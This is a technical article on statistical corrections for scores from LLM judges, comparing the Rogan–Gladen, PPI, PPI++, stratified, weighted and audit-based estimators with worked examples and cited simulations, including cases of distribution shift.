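| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores ranked the models correctly in most splits, and correcting them with few calibration items added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias. The correction could change the ranking only because each model had its own estimated error rates. If an evaluator applies the same pair of error rates to every model and J is positive, a higher raw score gives a higher corrected score, so the ranking stays the same.

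The same trade-off appears with grades on a longer scale, where the evaluator inverts the full table of probabilities linking true grades to assigned ones. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that graded 1,000 conference papers on a six-step scale and was biased towards the middle grades. They used 200 papers for calibration. The true number of "weak accept" papers was 250. The judge's average count was 312, and the correction reduced this average to 265. For "weak reject", the true number was 300, the judge's average was 322 and the corrected average was 280. The spread across the ten simulations implies that a single corrected count in either category would typically vary by about 37 papers. That is smaller than the judge's error of 62 for "weak accept" but larger than its error of 22 for "weak reject".

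### Moving the pass mark

An evaluator who needs only a pass-or-fail decision can correct the pass mark instead of the score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this for failure rates. Suppose a system may fail on at most 10% of inputs, and the judge flags 80% of real failures and 5% of sound outputs. A system exactly at the limit would have a flag rate of 0.05 + (0.80 − 0.05) × 0.10, or 12.5%, so the evaluator tests whether the observed flag rate is below 12.5%. This avoids dividing by J, but the new pass mark is only as reliable as the two error rates used to calculate it.

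### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023 as a general way to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. It corrects a score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. If 1 stands for "correct" or "accepted" and 0 for the opposite, then:

PPI estimate = average verdict on the test set + average of (trusted label − verdict) on the calibration set

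In the worked case, the average verdict on the test set is 0.54. Of the 200 outputs in the calibration set, 80 are correct and the labeller accepts 108, so the average gap is (80 − 108) ÷ 200, or −0.14. Adding this gap to the average verdict gives an estimate of 0.40.

The advantage comes from the gap being 0 whenever the labeller is right. If the labeller rarely errs, the gap is nearly always 0, so a few trusted labels are enough to estimate its average. If the labeller errs often, the gap can vary more than the trusted labels do, and an evaluator would then do better to average the trusted labels alone.

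A tuned version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the verdicts get:

PPI++ estimate = average trusted label + λ × (average verdict on the test set − average verdict on the calibration set)

This is ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and the average of the trusted labels when λ = 0. The term in brackets corrects for luck in drawing the calibration set. If the labeller accepts 57% of calibration outputs but only 54% of test outputs, the system probably did a little better on the calibration items than it does in general. The estimate should therefore come down, and ordinary PPI lowers it by the full three points.

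That is too much for this labeller. On the calibration set, 72 of the 108 accepted outputs (67%) and 8 of the 92 rejected ones (9%) are correct. Each acceptance in place of a rejection therefore adds 0.58 expected correct outputs, not 1. Because the average verdict on the test set is slightly noisy, the best λ is 0.58 × 1,000 ÷ 1,200 = 0.48, which lowers the estimate by 1.4 points.

If a labeller's verdicts carry no information, accepted and rejected outputs are equally likely to be correct and the best λ is 0, so PPI++ falls back on the trusted labels. With the best λ, the variance of the PPI++ estimate is never higher than that of an estimate from the trusted labels alone. An evaluator has to estimate λ from the data, usually from the same calibration set, so this guarantee is only approximate in small samples.

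The table compares the methods on the worked case. The last column gives the number of trusted labels that would achieve the same precision without the labeller.

| Method | 95% margin, 1,000 test items | 95% margin, unlimited test items | Equivalent trusted labels, unlimited test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 200 trusted labels | ±0.068 | ±0.068 | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.106 | ±0.093 | 107 |
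| PPI | ±0.069 | ±0.062 | 240 |
| PPI++ | ±0.057 | ±0.055 | 307 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse here than ignoring the labeller and using only the trusted labels. If the labeller were less accurate, with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen margin with 1,000 test items would grow to ±0.37. PPI++ would reduce λ to 0.16 and have a margin of ±0.067, almost the same as with the trusted labels alone.

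### Which correction to use

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples whenever calibration and test items come from the same distribution and the labeller is better than chance but imperfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ does as well as any method can without further assumptions. Maximum likelihood, which fits the true accuracy and both error rates to all the data at once, does equally well in large samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also includes the error rates in a maximum-likelihood estimate, with added constraints.

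Rogan–Gladen does worse because it uses the 200 trusted labels only to estimate the labeller's error rates on correct and incorrect outputs. It doesn't use the fact that 80 of the 200 outputs were correct, which is direct evidence about the system's accuracy when the calibration set is a random sample.

Chen and colleagues measured the difference in simulations with 2,000 items, of which 1%, 5% or 10% had trusted labels. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary PPI. Rogan–Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased when there were only about 20 trusted labels.

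The simulated judges had sensitivity and specificity of at most 0.8, and the methods differ less when the judge is more accurate. If both rates were 0.95 in the worked case, the margins with 1,000 test items would be ±0.048 for Rogan–Gladen and ±0.039 for PPI++, both clearly narrower than the ±0.068 from trusted labels alone.

Chen and colleagues also used votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They had 414 to 494 votes for each pair and used a tenth for calibration. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had estimated Youden indices between 0.14 and 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% Rogan–Gladen intervals averaged 0.76 to 0.96 in width, so they gave almost no information about a win rate, which can only lie between 0 and 1. PPI intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The raw scores performed worst, and for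 some pairs and judges their intervals never contained the true win rate.

These results favour PPI++ over the other corrections, but the comparison leaves out using the trusted labels alone. With a win rate near 0.5, the usual formula gives a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide from 41 to 49 trusted labels. These two judges' verdicts therefore seem to have added no precision.

Rogan–Gladen is worth using when the calibration set is not a random sample of the test items. Lee and colleagues point out that PPI needs the average gap to be the same in both sets, whereas Rogan–Gladen needs only the two error rates to be the same. If the 200 calibration items in the worked case were 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, chosen to measure both error rates well, PPI would give 0.44 and Rogan–Gladen would still give 0.40, because it ignores the share of correct outputs in the calibration set. An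 evaluator with a fresh random sample should therefore prefer PPI++, while one who must use an older or deliberately balanced set has a reason to accept Rogan–Gladen's wider intervals.

PPI++ is also easier to extend to graded scores because it needs no table of error probabilities. However, a single λ can waste information if the steps on the judge's scale are uneven. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge whose three ratings corresponded to unevenly spaced levels of quality. All the corrected intervals remained valid, but the narrowest came from estimating the average true quality separately for each rating, or from fitting a flexible curve.

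### When the cheap labeller is worth using

Correction requires trusted labels, which an evaluator could instead use to estimate the system's accuracy directly. Lee and colleagues ask when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a better estimate from the same trusted labels. They assume an unlimited number of test items, the most favourable case for using the labeller, so that only the calibration set adds uncertainty.

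With m trusted labels, the variance of their average is a(1 − a) ÷ m, where a is the true accuracy. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, the Rogan–Gladen variance is q(1 − q) ÷ (m × J²). The m cancels from the comparison, so a bigger labelling budget does not change which method wins. Rogan–Gladen wins if:

q(1 − q) ÷ J² < a(1 − a)

The right-hand side is largest, at 0.25, when the system is right half the time. Since J is 2q − 1, 4q(1 − q) equals 1 − J², and the condition becomes J² > 0.5. J must therefore be above 0.707, which requires sensitivity and specificity above 0.854. The labeller must be even more accurate if the system is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

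| True accuracy of the system | Sensitivity and specificity needed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.854 |
| 0.80 | 0.890 |
| 0.90 | 0.929 |
| 0.95 | 0.958 |

Lee and colleagues checked seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving an early open model, Alpaca-13B. None met the condition, although the stronger judges came closer. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of responses to instructions, one of four judges, GPT-4.1-mini, met it when estimating GPT-4's win rate. GPT-4.1-mini had failed on Chatbot Arena, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge. A high J is harder to reach on Chatbot Arena than on questions with a definite answer, because people's votes partly reflect taste and no judge can predict every vote.

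This condition applies only to Rogan–Gladen. Any labeller with information about correctness reduces the variance of the PPI++ estimate to some extent, so the evaluator needs to know whether the reduction is large enough to justify the effort of running and checking the labeller.

### The factor-of-two limit

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* gives an upper bound on that saving. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts and trusted labels on the same outputs, then even with unlimited verdicts:

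largest possible saving factor = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

A factor of 2 means that 100 trusted labels plus the verdicts are as informative as 200 trusted labels alone. In the worked case, ρ² is 0.348 and the factor is 1.53, so 200 trusted labels plus the verdicts are as informative as 307 trusted labels alone. No unbiased estimator that uses yes-or-no verdicts and a random sample of trusted labels can beat this bound.

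The main theorem of *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* applies when a judge's verdicts agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the system it grades is right. In that case, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the saving factor is at most 2.

A numerical example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that a system gives 950 correct outputs and 50 incorrect ones, and that the judge is also right on 950 of the 1,000. The judge would have been right equally often by accepting everything, so its rejections must be wrong as often as they are right. In the best case, it rejects all 50 incorrect outputs along with 50 correct ones. It then never accepts an incorrect output, but trusted labels are still needed to determine how many of the rejected outputs are correct. The remaining variance is 100 × 0.25 = 25, compared with 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 47.5 without the judge.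 Even in this best case, the saving factor is only 47.5 ÷ 25, or 1.9.

A judge with high agreement may not reduce the number of trusted labels needed at all. If a judge accepted 95% of this system's outputs at random, it would agree with the truth about 90% of the time, and its raw score would be exactly right on average. But an evaluator could not know the score was right without trusted labels, and the judge's random verdicts would not reduce the number required.

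With unlimited test items, Rogan–Gladen beats trusted labels alone exactly when ρ² > 0.5. The bound means that a judge no more accurate than the system cannot meet this condition, so an evaluator who has such a judge and a random sample of trusted labels should average those labels rather than use Rogan–Gladen.

Experiments on real models mostly found savings below the theorem's twofold limit. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the best possible savings factor exceeded 2 only when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it approached 2 for some models but never reached it. These models date from 2024 and earlier. Newer judges are more accurate, but so are the systems they grade, and the theorem depends only on how their accuracies compare. To estimate an accuracy near 0.5 to within three percentage points, an evaluator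 needs about 1,070 trusted labels without a judge, and at least half as many with a judge that is no more accurate than the system.

Judges that give a probability instead of a yes or no can do somewhat better. When Llama 3.1 405B gave a probability for each answer, the savings factor rose for every system. It stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet but slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge.

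The limit is higher when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from 2 to 4. A judge with access to a source document or a reliable reference answer may make fewer mistakes than the system even when it could not do the system's task as well itself. The limit can also be higher for cheaper, weaker systems, since a strong judge may be much more accurate than they are.

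An evaluator can also use fewer labels by calibrating a judge once and applying the same error rates to many systems. The factor-of-two limit does not apply here, because it holds only when the evaluator estimates the judge's bias separately for each system. With ten systems, 500 shared labels would average 50 per system. This approach requires the judge to have the same error rates on all ten systems. Mistral Large did not meet that condition when it graded biology answers from Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3.

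## When the labeller's error rates change with the inputs

Reusing one system's error rates for another is one example of a more general problem. A calibration set helps correct a score only if the quantity the correction relies on is the same there as on the test set. If the evaluator draws the calibration items at random from the test items, every quantity matches apart from sampling noise. An older calibration set, or one built from a different system's outputs, may not match, and the resulting error in the corrected score depends on which quantity the correction uses.

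### What each correction holds fixed

Lee and colleagues compare the assumptions behind several corrections. The table restates these assumptions and adds the estimate each method would give in the running example, where familiar items make up 90% of the calibration set and 50% of the test set, and the true accuracy on the test set is 0.60. These estimates leave out sampling noise.

| Method | What must be the same in both sets | Estimate |
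|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Nothing, but wrong acceptances must equal wrong rejections on the test set | 0.725 |
| Average of the old trusted labels | Share of correct outputs | 0.760 |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI) | Average gap between trusted label and verdict | 0.724 |
| PPI++ with a large test set | Chance that an accepted output is correct, and that a rejected one is | 0.732 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.714 |

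The best method removes only about one point of the raw score's 12.5-point error, so every method is still more than 11 points from the truth.

The last four methods are closer relatives than they look. Fiedler shows that Rogan–Gladen has the same form as PPI++, with a different weight λ:

estimate = accuracy on the calibration set + λ × (acceptance rate on the test set − acceptance rate on the calibration set)

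Averaging the old labels is equivalent to using λ = 0, and ordinary PPI uses λ = 1. In the running example, PPI++ uses a λ of about 0.79, and Rogan–Gladen uses 1 ÷ J, or 1.27. The acceptance rate falls by 3.6 points between the two sets, while accuracy falls by 16, so an estimate of 0.60 would need a λ of about 4.4. Nothing in the pooled calibration data supports a value that high.

### When only the share of correct outputs changes

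Rogan–Gladen's choice of λ is correct under prevalence shift. Under such a shift, the acceptance rate changes by J points for each point of change in true accuracy, so dividing the change in acceptance rate by J gives the exact change in accuracy. Any other λ underestimates or overestimates the change.

Lee and colleagues showed this in a simulation. The judge had sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 in both the calibration and test sets, and the system's true accuracy on the test set was 0.50. They varied the share of correct outputs in the calibration set from 0.25 to 0.75. The Rogan–Gladen correction was unbiased at every share, while the other corrections were biased whenever the share differed from 0.50.

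The formula above gives the size of these biases. With a calibration share of 0.75, Rogan–Gladen gives an estimate of 0.50, PPI gives 0.60, PPI++ gives 0.66, and averaging the old labels gives 0.75. PPI++ does worse than ordinary PPI because it puts more weight on the old trusted labels, which is sensible only if they come from a random sample of the test items. If the labeller's verdicts carried no information, PPI++ would give them no weight and return the accuracy on the old calibration set, however much the system had changed.

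A calibration set deliberately balanced between correct and incorrect outputs is the clearest case of prevalence shift, provided the evaluator draws each kind at random from the same system's outputs.

Lee and colleagues describe their method as unbiased under distribution shift, but their result covers only shifts that leave the judge's sensitivity and specificity the same in both sets. They assume this holds because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both. However, a labeller's pooled error rates can change with the mix of items even when the labeller stays the same, as they do in the running example. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or the type of prompt could break their assumption.

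Pure prevalence shift may be uncommon outside deliberately balanced sets, because the system's accuracy and the labeller's error rates often change together. A new batch of test items often has a lower share of correct outputs because the items are harder, and labellers also tend to make more mistakes on harder items. A stronger system raises the share of correct outputs, but its remaining mistakes may be more plausible and so harder for labellers to catch.

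### The bias when error rates differ

Ameur and colleagues derive what happens when an evaluator applies Rogan–Gladen with error rates that no longer hold. Let a be the true accuracy on the test set, and let s and t be the labeller's sensitivity and specificity there. The expected raw score is a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − t). The evaluator corrects it with the calibration set's sensitivity s₀, specificity t₀ and Youden index J₀:

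corrected score = (a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − t) + t₀ − 1) ÷ J₀

Subtracting the true accuracy, written as a × J₀ ÷ J₀, leaves:

bias = (a × (s − s₀) + (1 − a) × (t₀ − t)) ÷ J₀

In the running example, sensitivity is 0.95 in both sets, so the first term is zero. The second term is 0.40 × (0.8375 − 0.6125), or 0.09. Dividing by 0.7875 gives a bias of 0.114, which is the difference between the corrected score of 0.714 and the true score.

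A drop in specificity raises the corrected score and a drop in sensitivity lowers it, so drops in both can cancel. For example, if both rates fall by ten points and the system is right half the time, the corrected score is still accurate on average. But an evaluator can't know that the errors have cancelled without new trusted labels.

A labeller can also be poor without causing this bias. Ameur and colleagues express the change in sensitivity as a covariance between the labeller's sensitivity on each kind of output and how much more common that kind is on the test set. The covariance is taken over the correct outputs in the calibration set, and the same holds for specificity and incorrect outputs. The bias therefore requires error rates that differ between kinds of output, and a change of mix that favours the kinds where the labeller is unusually good or bad, such as the unfamiliar items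 in the running example.

So far the correction has done little good and no harm, but it can also make a score less accurate. Suppose a labeller has sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 on the calibration set. On the test set its specificity is still 0.9, but its sensitivity is 0.6, perhaps because the agent runs are longer. If the system is right 60% of the time, the raw score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. Correcting it with the calibration-set error rates gives (0.40 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.375, which is further from the true value of 0.6.

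This happens because Rogan–Gladen always moves a score away from the level at which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel, which is 0.50 for the old error rates. The raw score is below 0.50 because the labeller now rejects many correct outputs. Under the old error rates, a score that low would mean that wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections, so the correction lowers it further. If sensitivity had fallen only to 0.8, the raw score would have been 0.52 and the correction would have moved it slightly in the right direction, to 0.525.

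With 1,000 test items and 100 calibration outputs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.44. This interval accounts for sampling noise in the old error rates, but not for the possibility that those rates no longer apply.

The correction also ranks a worse system above a better one whenever the worse system's bias exceeds the better one's by more than the true gap between their scores. Ameur and colleagues illustrated this with a partly synthetic benchmark of four agents, in which the judge's errors depended on the kind of run. They gave the correction the exact pooled error rates of the calibration distribution, so noise in those rates could not have caused any failure. The corrected scores were still off by 0.168 on average, and their nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 1.6% of the time. The correction never ranked all four agents correctly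 in 250 repetitions. When it used the exact error rates for each kind of run instead, the average error fell to 0.018.

The benchmark shows how badly one pair of error rates can fail, but not how often, because its designers chose how strongly the errors varied. Some evidence from real runs comes from an analysis of web-agent judges that Ameur and colleagues cite but did not rerun. In that analysis, calibrating a judge on all the agents but one and then correcting the remaining agent's score left biases from −18.6 to +9.7 percentage points.

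### Comparing two systems with one calibration set

Fiedler tested the effect on real answers by asking which of two models was more accurate. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, whose answer key gave a trusted label for every answer. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions formed the calibration set, and the rest the test set.

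The main comparison imitated a common situation in which a developer has trusted labels for an existing model and wants to evaluate a new one cheaply. Fiedler estimated each judge's error rates from Qwen 2.5's answers alone and used those rates to correct both models' scores. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points. PPI++ used separate labels for each model but the same total number as the shared calibration.

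| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | True difference | Raw | Rogan–Gladen, shared | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

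In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the corrected scores put it far behind. With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% interval for the corrected difference ran from −49 to −19 points, so an evaluator would have been confident, wrongly, that Gemma 3 was less accurate.

The raw difference had the wrong sign before the correction, and the shared calibration made the error larger. When the correction uses the same error rates for both models, the specificity terms cancel, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. Here J is 0.38, so a raw difference of −12.7 becomes roughly −33.

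The problem came mostly from the difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, while its specificity was low for both, at 0.40 and 0.35. Its raw score for Gemma 3 was 0.70, already below the true accuracy of 0.77. Correcting that score with Qwen 2.5's error rates lowered it to 0.24, for the same reason that the correction lowered 0.40 to 0.375 in the invented case above. The bias formula accounts for about 46 points of the 52-point error, and chance differences between the calibration and test questions could explain the rest.

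It is less clear why the judges rejected so many correct answers from Gemma 3. Both judges accepted 74.6% of them, which suggests that the cause lies in the answers rather than in one judge. The answer key covers only the final letter, while the judges had to assess the reasoning. If Gemma 3 more often reached the right letter through faulty or incomplete reasoning, some of the judges' apparent mistakes would be reasonable verdicts under a different standard. The correction would still fail, because it requires equal error rates regardless of why the errors occur.

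The mathematics results show the risk of relying on diagnostics. The two models were almost equally accurate, and for both judges the interval for the difference in J included zero, so an evaluator could have concluded that it was safe to share the calibration. Yet both corrected comparisons put Gemma 3 significantly behind. When two systems are nearly tied, a small difference in the judge's error rates is enough to make one falsely appear better.

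A shared correction can also spoil a comparison that was accurate by luck. On law questions, both models' true accuracy was about 0.3, but it was about 0.7 when measured with Mistral Large's labels. The two overestimates were almost equal, so the uncorrected difference between the models was +2.5 points, close to the true +2.6. The shared correction changed it to +12.6.

Calibrating separately for each model avoids assuming that the labeller's error rates are the same for both, but it requires labels for each. In biology, this improved the Rogan–Gladen estimate little, even with twice as many labels, because the Youden index for Gemma 3 was close to zero. With Mistral Large, the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ did better, coming closer to the true difference than the shared correction in seven of eight comparisons across mathematics, biology, law and engineering, with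 the same number of labels.

In biology, PPI++ got the sign right but overestimated Gemma 3's lead by about ten points, and most of its intervals missed the true value. Every biology estimate used the same random division of 717 questions, so one unlucky division could have produced all of these misses.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a calibration set across them. That check requires the labels that sharing was meant to make unnecessary. Sharing can reduce labelling for later systems if the judge proves stable across several systems and the evaluator is willing to assume that the next one will be similar.

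### Correcting each region separately

If the error rates are constant within regions but differ between them, the evaluator can apply Rogan–Gladen in each region and then average the results using the test set's mix. In the running example:

familiar items: (0.77 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.90 = 0.80

unfamiliar items: (0.68 + 0.50 − 1) ÷ 0.45 = 0.40

Familiar and unfamiliar items each make up half of the test set, so the estimate is 0.60, exactly the true value. Lee and colleagues suggest this approach for future work and give the example of separate error rates for short and long responses. Ameur and colleagues prove that it works if, within each region, the error rates are the same for every system, J is not zero, and the calibration set has support for both correct and incorrect outputs.

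Because error rates are estimated separately for each region, a rarely sampled region can make the whole estimate imprecise. For example, an evaluation might use 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items in the original mix, with only about 12 of the calibration items being incorrect outputs on unfamiliar items. The 95% margin is then about ±0.21, giving an interval from 0.39 to 0.81. The estimate is right on average but too imprecise to be of much use in a single evaluation.

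Dividing 200 calibration items equally between the two regions would reduce the margin to about ±0.10, the same as using 1,000 items in the original mix. An evaluator who can see that the test set contains many unfamiliar items should therefore label more of those, even without the budget for a larger calibration set.

The method also depends on choosing the right regions. Correcting by subject alone would not have fixed Fiedler's biology comparison, and if the evaluator leaves out any important feature, the bias will remain within the regions.

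### Weighting the calibration items

An evaluator can also make the calibration set resemble the test set by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of item, rather than working with each region's error rates. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) combines such weights with PPI. Each labelled item's weight equals the odds that an item with its features has no trusted label, so items of a kind that rarely has trusted labels count for more.

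In the running example, this means weighting familiar items by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 0.56, and unfamiliar ones by 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. The weighted calibration set has an accuracy of 0.60 and an acceptance rate of 0.725, as on the test set. The average gap between trusted label and verdict becomes −0.125, and adding it to the raw score of 0.725 gives 0.60.

With 200 calibration items and 1,000 test items, the margin is about ±0.11, roughly half the margin from correcting each region. PPI keeps the advantage over Rogan–Gladen that it has on a random sample, but the weighting still loses information. Because 20 unfamiliar calibration items represent half of the test set, the 200 labels are only as informative as about 70 labels drawn from the test mix.

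The greater precision depends on a stronger assumption. Within each region, both the system's accuracy and the labeller's error rates must be the same in the two sets. That is reasonable when one system produced all the outputs and only the mix of questions has changed. It fails when the labels were collected on an older system's answers. Suppose a new system is right on 20% of unfamiliar items, instead of 40%, and is otherwise unchanged. The true accuracy on the test set is then 0.50. Correcting each region gives 0.50, but weighted PPI gives 0.555, because it uses the average gap measured on the old system's answers.

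Zou and colleagues state two conditions for the weights. Among items with the same recorded features, whether an item has a trusted label must not depend on its correctness. Every kind of item must also have some chance of having a trusted label and some chance of not having one. The second condition could easily fail in one of their examples, where a social media company checks comments by hand only if they come from accounts with many followers. The company would then have no labelled comments from small accounts to weight up, and it could use comments from large accounts instead only by assuming that account size makes no difference.

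If the evaluator decided which items to label, the evaluator knows the labelling probabilities. Otherwise, the evaluator must estimate them with a statistical model of which items got labels, and a badly wrong model gives wrong weights. Zou and colleagues prove that, under their conditions and in large samples, adding the predictions never makes the estimate less precise than using the weighted labels alone. They tested their estimators on simulated data and a wine-quality dataset, so their results do not show how well recorded features capture the differences that affect an LLM judge.

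### Limiting the error rates to a plausible range

When trusted labels are scarce, a judge's estimated error rates can be implausible by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* restricts the judge's sensitivity and specificity to plausible intervals and then finds the accuracy and error rates that best fit all the data. Its experiments measured how often a classifier mislabelled toxic comments and how often a chatbot gave unsafe answers. The restriction reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A version with separate intervals for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, and the gains were largest with few trusted labels.

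These gains apply to sampling noise, not to a change in the inputs. The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same distribution. It also calculates its intervals from the labelled outputs, setting each to contain the error rate with 75% probability. In the running example, 1,000 calibration items would give an interval for specificity of about 0.81 to 0.86. Specificity on the test set is 0.61, so restricting it to that interval would exclude the true value.

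*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* analyses a simpler case, in which the evaluator fixes both error rates at single values. If the values are wrong, the estimate stays biased however much data the evaluator collects. With few labels, the reduction in noise from fixing the rates can still outweigh this bias, but with many labels the unrestricted estimate is more accurate. For systems that rarely fail, the assumed rate at which the judge flags sound outputs matters most. At a failure rate of 10%, an error of one percentage point in that rate causes nine times as much bias as the same error in the share of failures that the judge catches.

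Intervals could help when the inputs change if they were based on knowledge of the new inputs. Suppose an evaluator knew that the labeller's sensitivity was still 0.95 and had good reason to believe that its specificity on the test set was between 0.50 and 0.85. The raw score of 0.725 would then imply a true accuracy between 0.50 and 0.72. That range is wide but contains the true value, whereas an interval taken from the old calibration set would mostly reflect how precisely the old error rates were estimated, and those rates are wrong for the new inputs. The evaluator might base the specificity range on experience with the same judge on a similar task. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* lists transferring error rates between tasks in this way as future work.

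### How many labels the regions need

The running example has two regions, both known to the evaluator. Real runs differ in many ways at once, and each additional feature multiplies the number of regions. Ameur and colleagues measured the consequences in a simulation that divided agent runs into 48 cells by length (four groups), type of task (four) and how heavily the agent used tools (three). They counted a cell as supported if it had at least five correct and five incorrect runs with trusted labels. For cells with too few labels, the correction used the pooled error rates.

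| Calibration labels | Average labels per cell | Share of the test mix in supported cells | Average error of the corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12.5 | 0.209 | 0.188 |
| 1,200 | 25 | 0.421 | 0.158 |
| 2,400 | 50 | 0.643 | 0.119 |
| 4,800 | 100 | 0.805 | 0.077 |

With 4,800 labels, each cell had 100 on average, but almost a fifth of the test mix was still in cells without support. The average is a poor guide to the emptiest cells, which may hold runs of a kind that was rare in calibration, or may lack either successes or failures. Five successes and five failures per cell is also a low standard, because a specificity estimated from five failures could easily be wrong by 20 points or more.

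The exact figures depend on how Ameur and colleagues built the simulation. An evaluator could use fewer labels by merging cells or by assuming that error rates change smoothly with length, but either step replaces missing data with an assumption about the labeller. Merging is safe only if the merged cells have similar error rates, and a smooth curve fitted to short runs may not hold for long ones.

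Weighting does not solve this problem, because an empty cell has no items to weight. Restricting the error rates can solve it only if the evaluator knows something about the labeller's behaviour in that cell. In the same simulation, an estimate that used new trusted labels for a random 12% of the test runs had an average error of 0.018 to 0.020 at every calibration size.

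## Auditing a random sample with trusted labels

The estimate that stayed accurate at every calibration size came from an audit, in which the evaluator chooses test items at random, with known probabilities, and experts label them. The evaluator can use these labels to measure both the system's accuracy and the reference labeller's mistakes on the current inputs. The estimate does not rely on an older calibration set, so it stays unbiased even if the mix of inputs, the system's accuracy or the labeller's behaviour has changed.

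The simplest audit ignores the labeller and averages the trusted labels. With 200 audited items in the running example, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or 0.035. Choi and colleagues compared this approach with using the labels to estimate a judge's error rates and then applying the Rogan–Gladen correction. On MMLU-Pro, the correction needed fewer labels for only 6 of 56 judge–system pairs, even assuming unlimited free verdicts and an ideal split of the labels between correct and incorrect outputs. It did best when GPT-5.5 graded Llama-3.1-8B, where it needed about 31% fewer labels. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5, the correction needed four times as many labels as simple averaging.

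The labeller's verdicts can still make an audit more precise, provided that wrong verdicts cannot bias the result.

### The augmented estimator

Statisticians developed a suitable method in the 1990s for studies with missing data. Its name, augmented inverse-probability weighting, describes its two parts. Every test item contributes a prediction, and every audited item also contributes a weighted correction:

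contribution of an item = prediction + (trusted label − prediction) ÷ audit probability

The prediction is the estimated chance that the output is correct, given what the evaluator knows before the audit, such as the region and the labeller's verdict. The bracket measures how far off the prediction was. Dividing by the audit probability makes each audited item stand for similar items that went unaudited, so the bracket for an item with a 10% chance of an audit counts ten times. The second term is zero for unaudited items. The estimate is the average contribution over the whole test set.

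An incorrect output might have a 10% audit probability and a badly wrong prediction of 0.9. Nine times in ten, nobody audits it and it contributes 0.9. One time in ten, an expert labels it 0 and it contributes 0.9 − 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = −8.1. Its average contribution is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−8.1) = 0, which is correct. With a better prediction of 0.2, the contributions are 0.2 and −1.8, and the average is still 0. For a correct output, the average is always 1. A bad prediction makes the contributions vary more, which makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

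Ameur and colleagues set out the conditions for this result. The evaluator must know the audit probabilities, every item must have some chance of an audit, and an item's prediction must not depend on its own trusted label. The evaluator can meet the last condition by cross-fitting, which means dividing the items into, say, five groups and predicting each group's outcomes from the audited items in the other four.

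Predictions can also come from an old calibration set. In the running example, the old set's totals suggest that 95% of accepted outputs and 16% of rejected ones are correct. Those two figures alone gave an estimate of 0.732. When they are used as predictions in a 200-item audit, the estimate averages the correct value, 0.60, with a standard error of 0.028. Predictions fitted perfectly to the new verdicts would give the same standard error to three decimal places.

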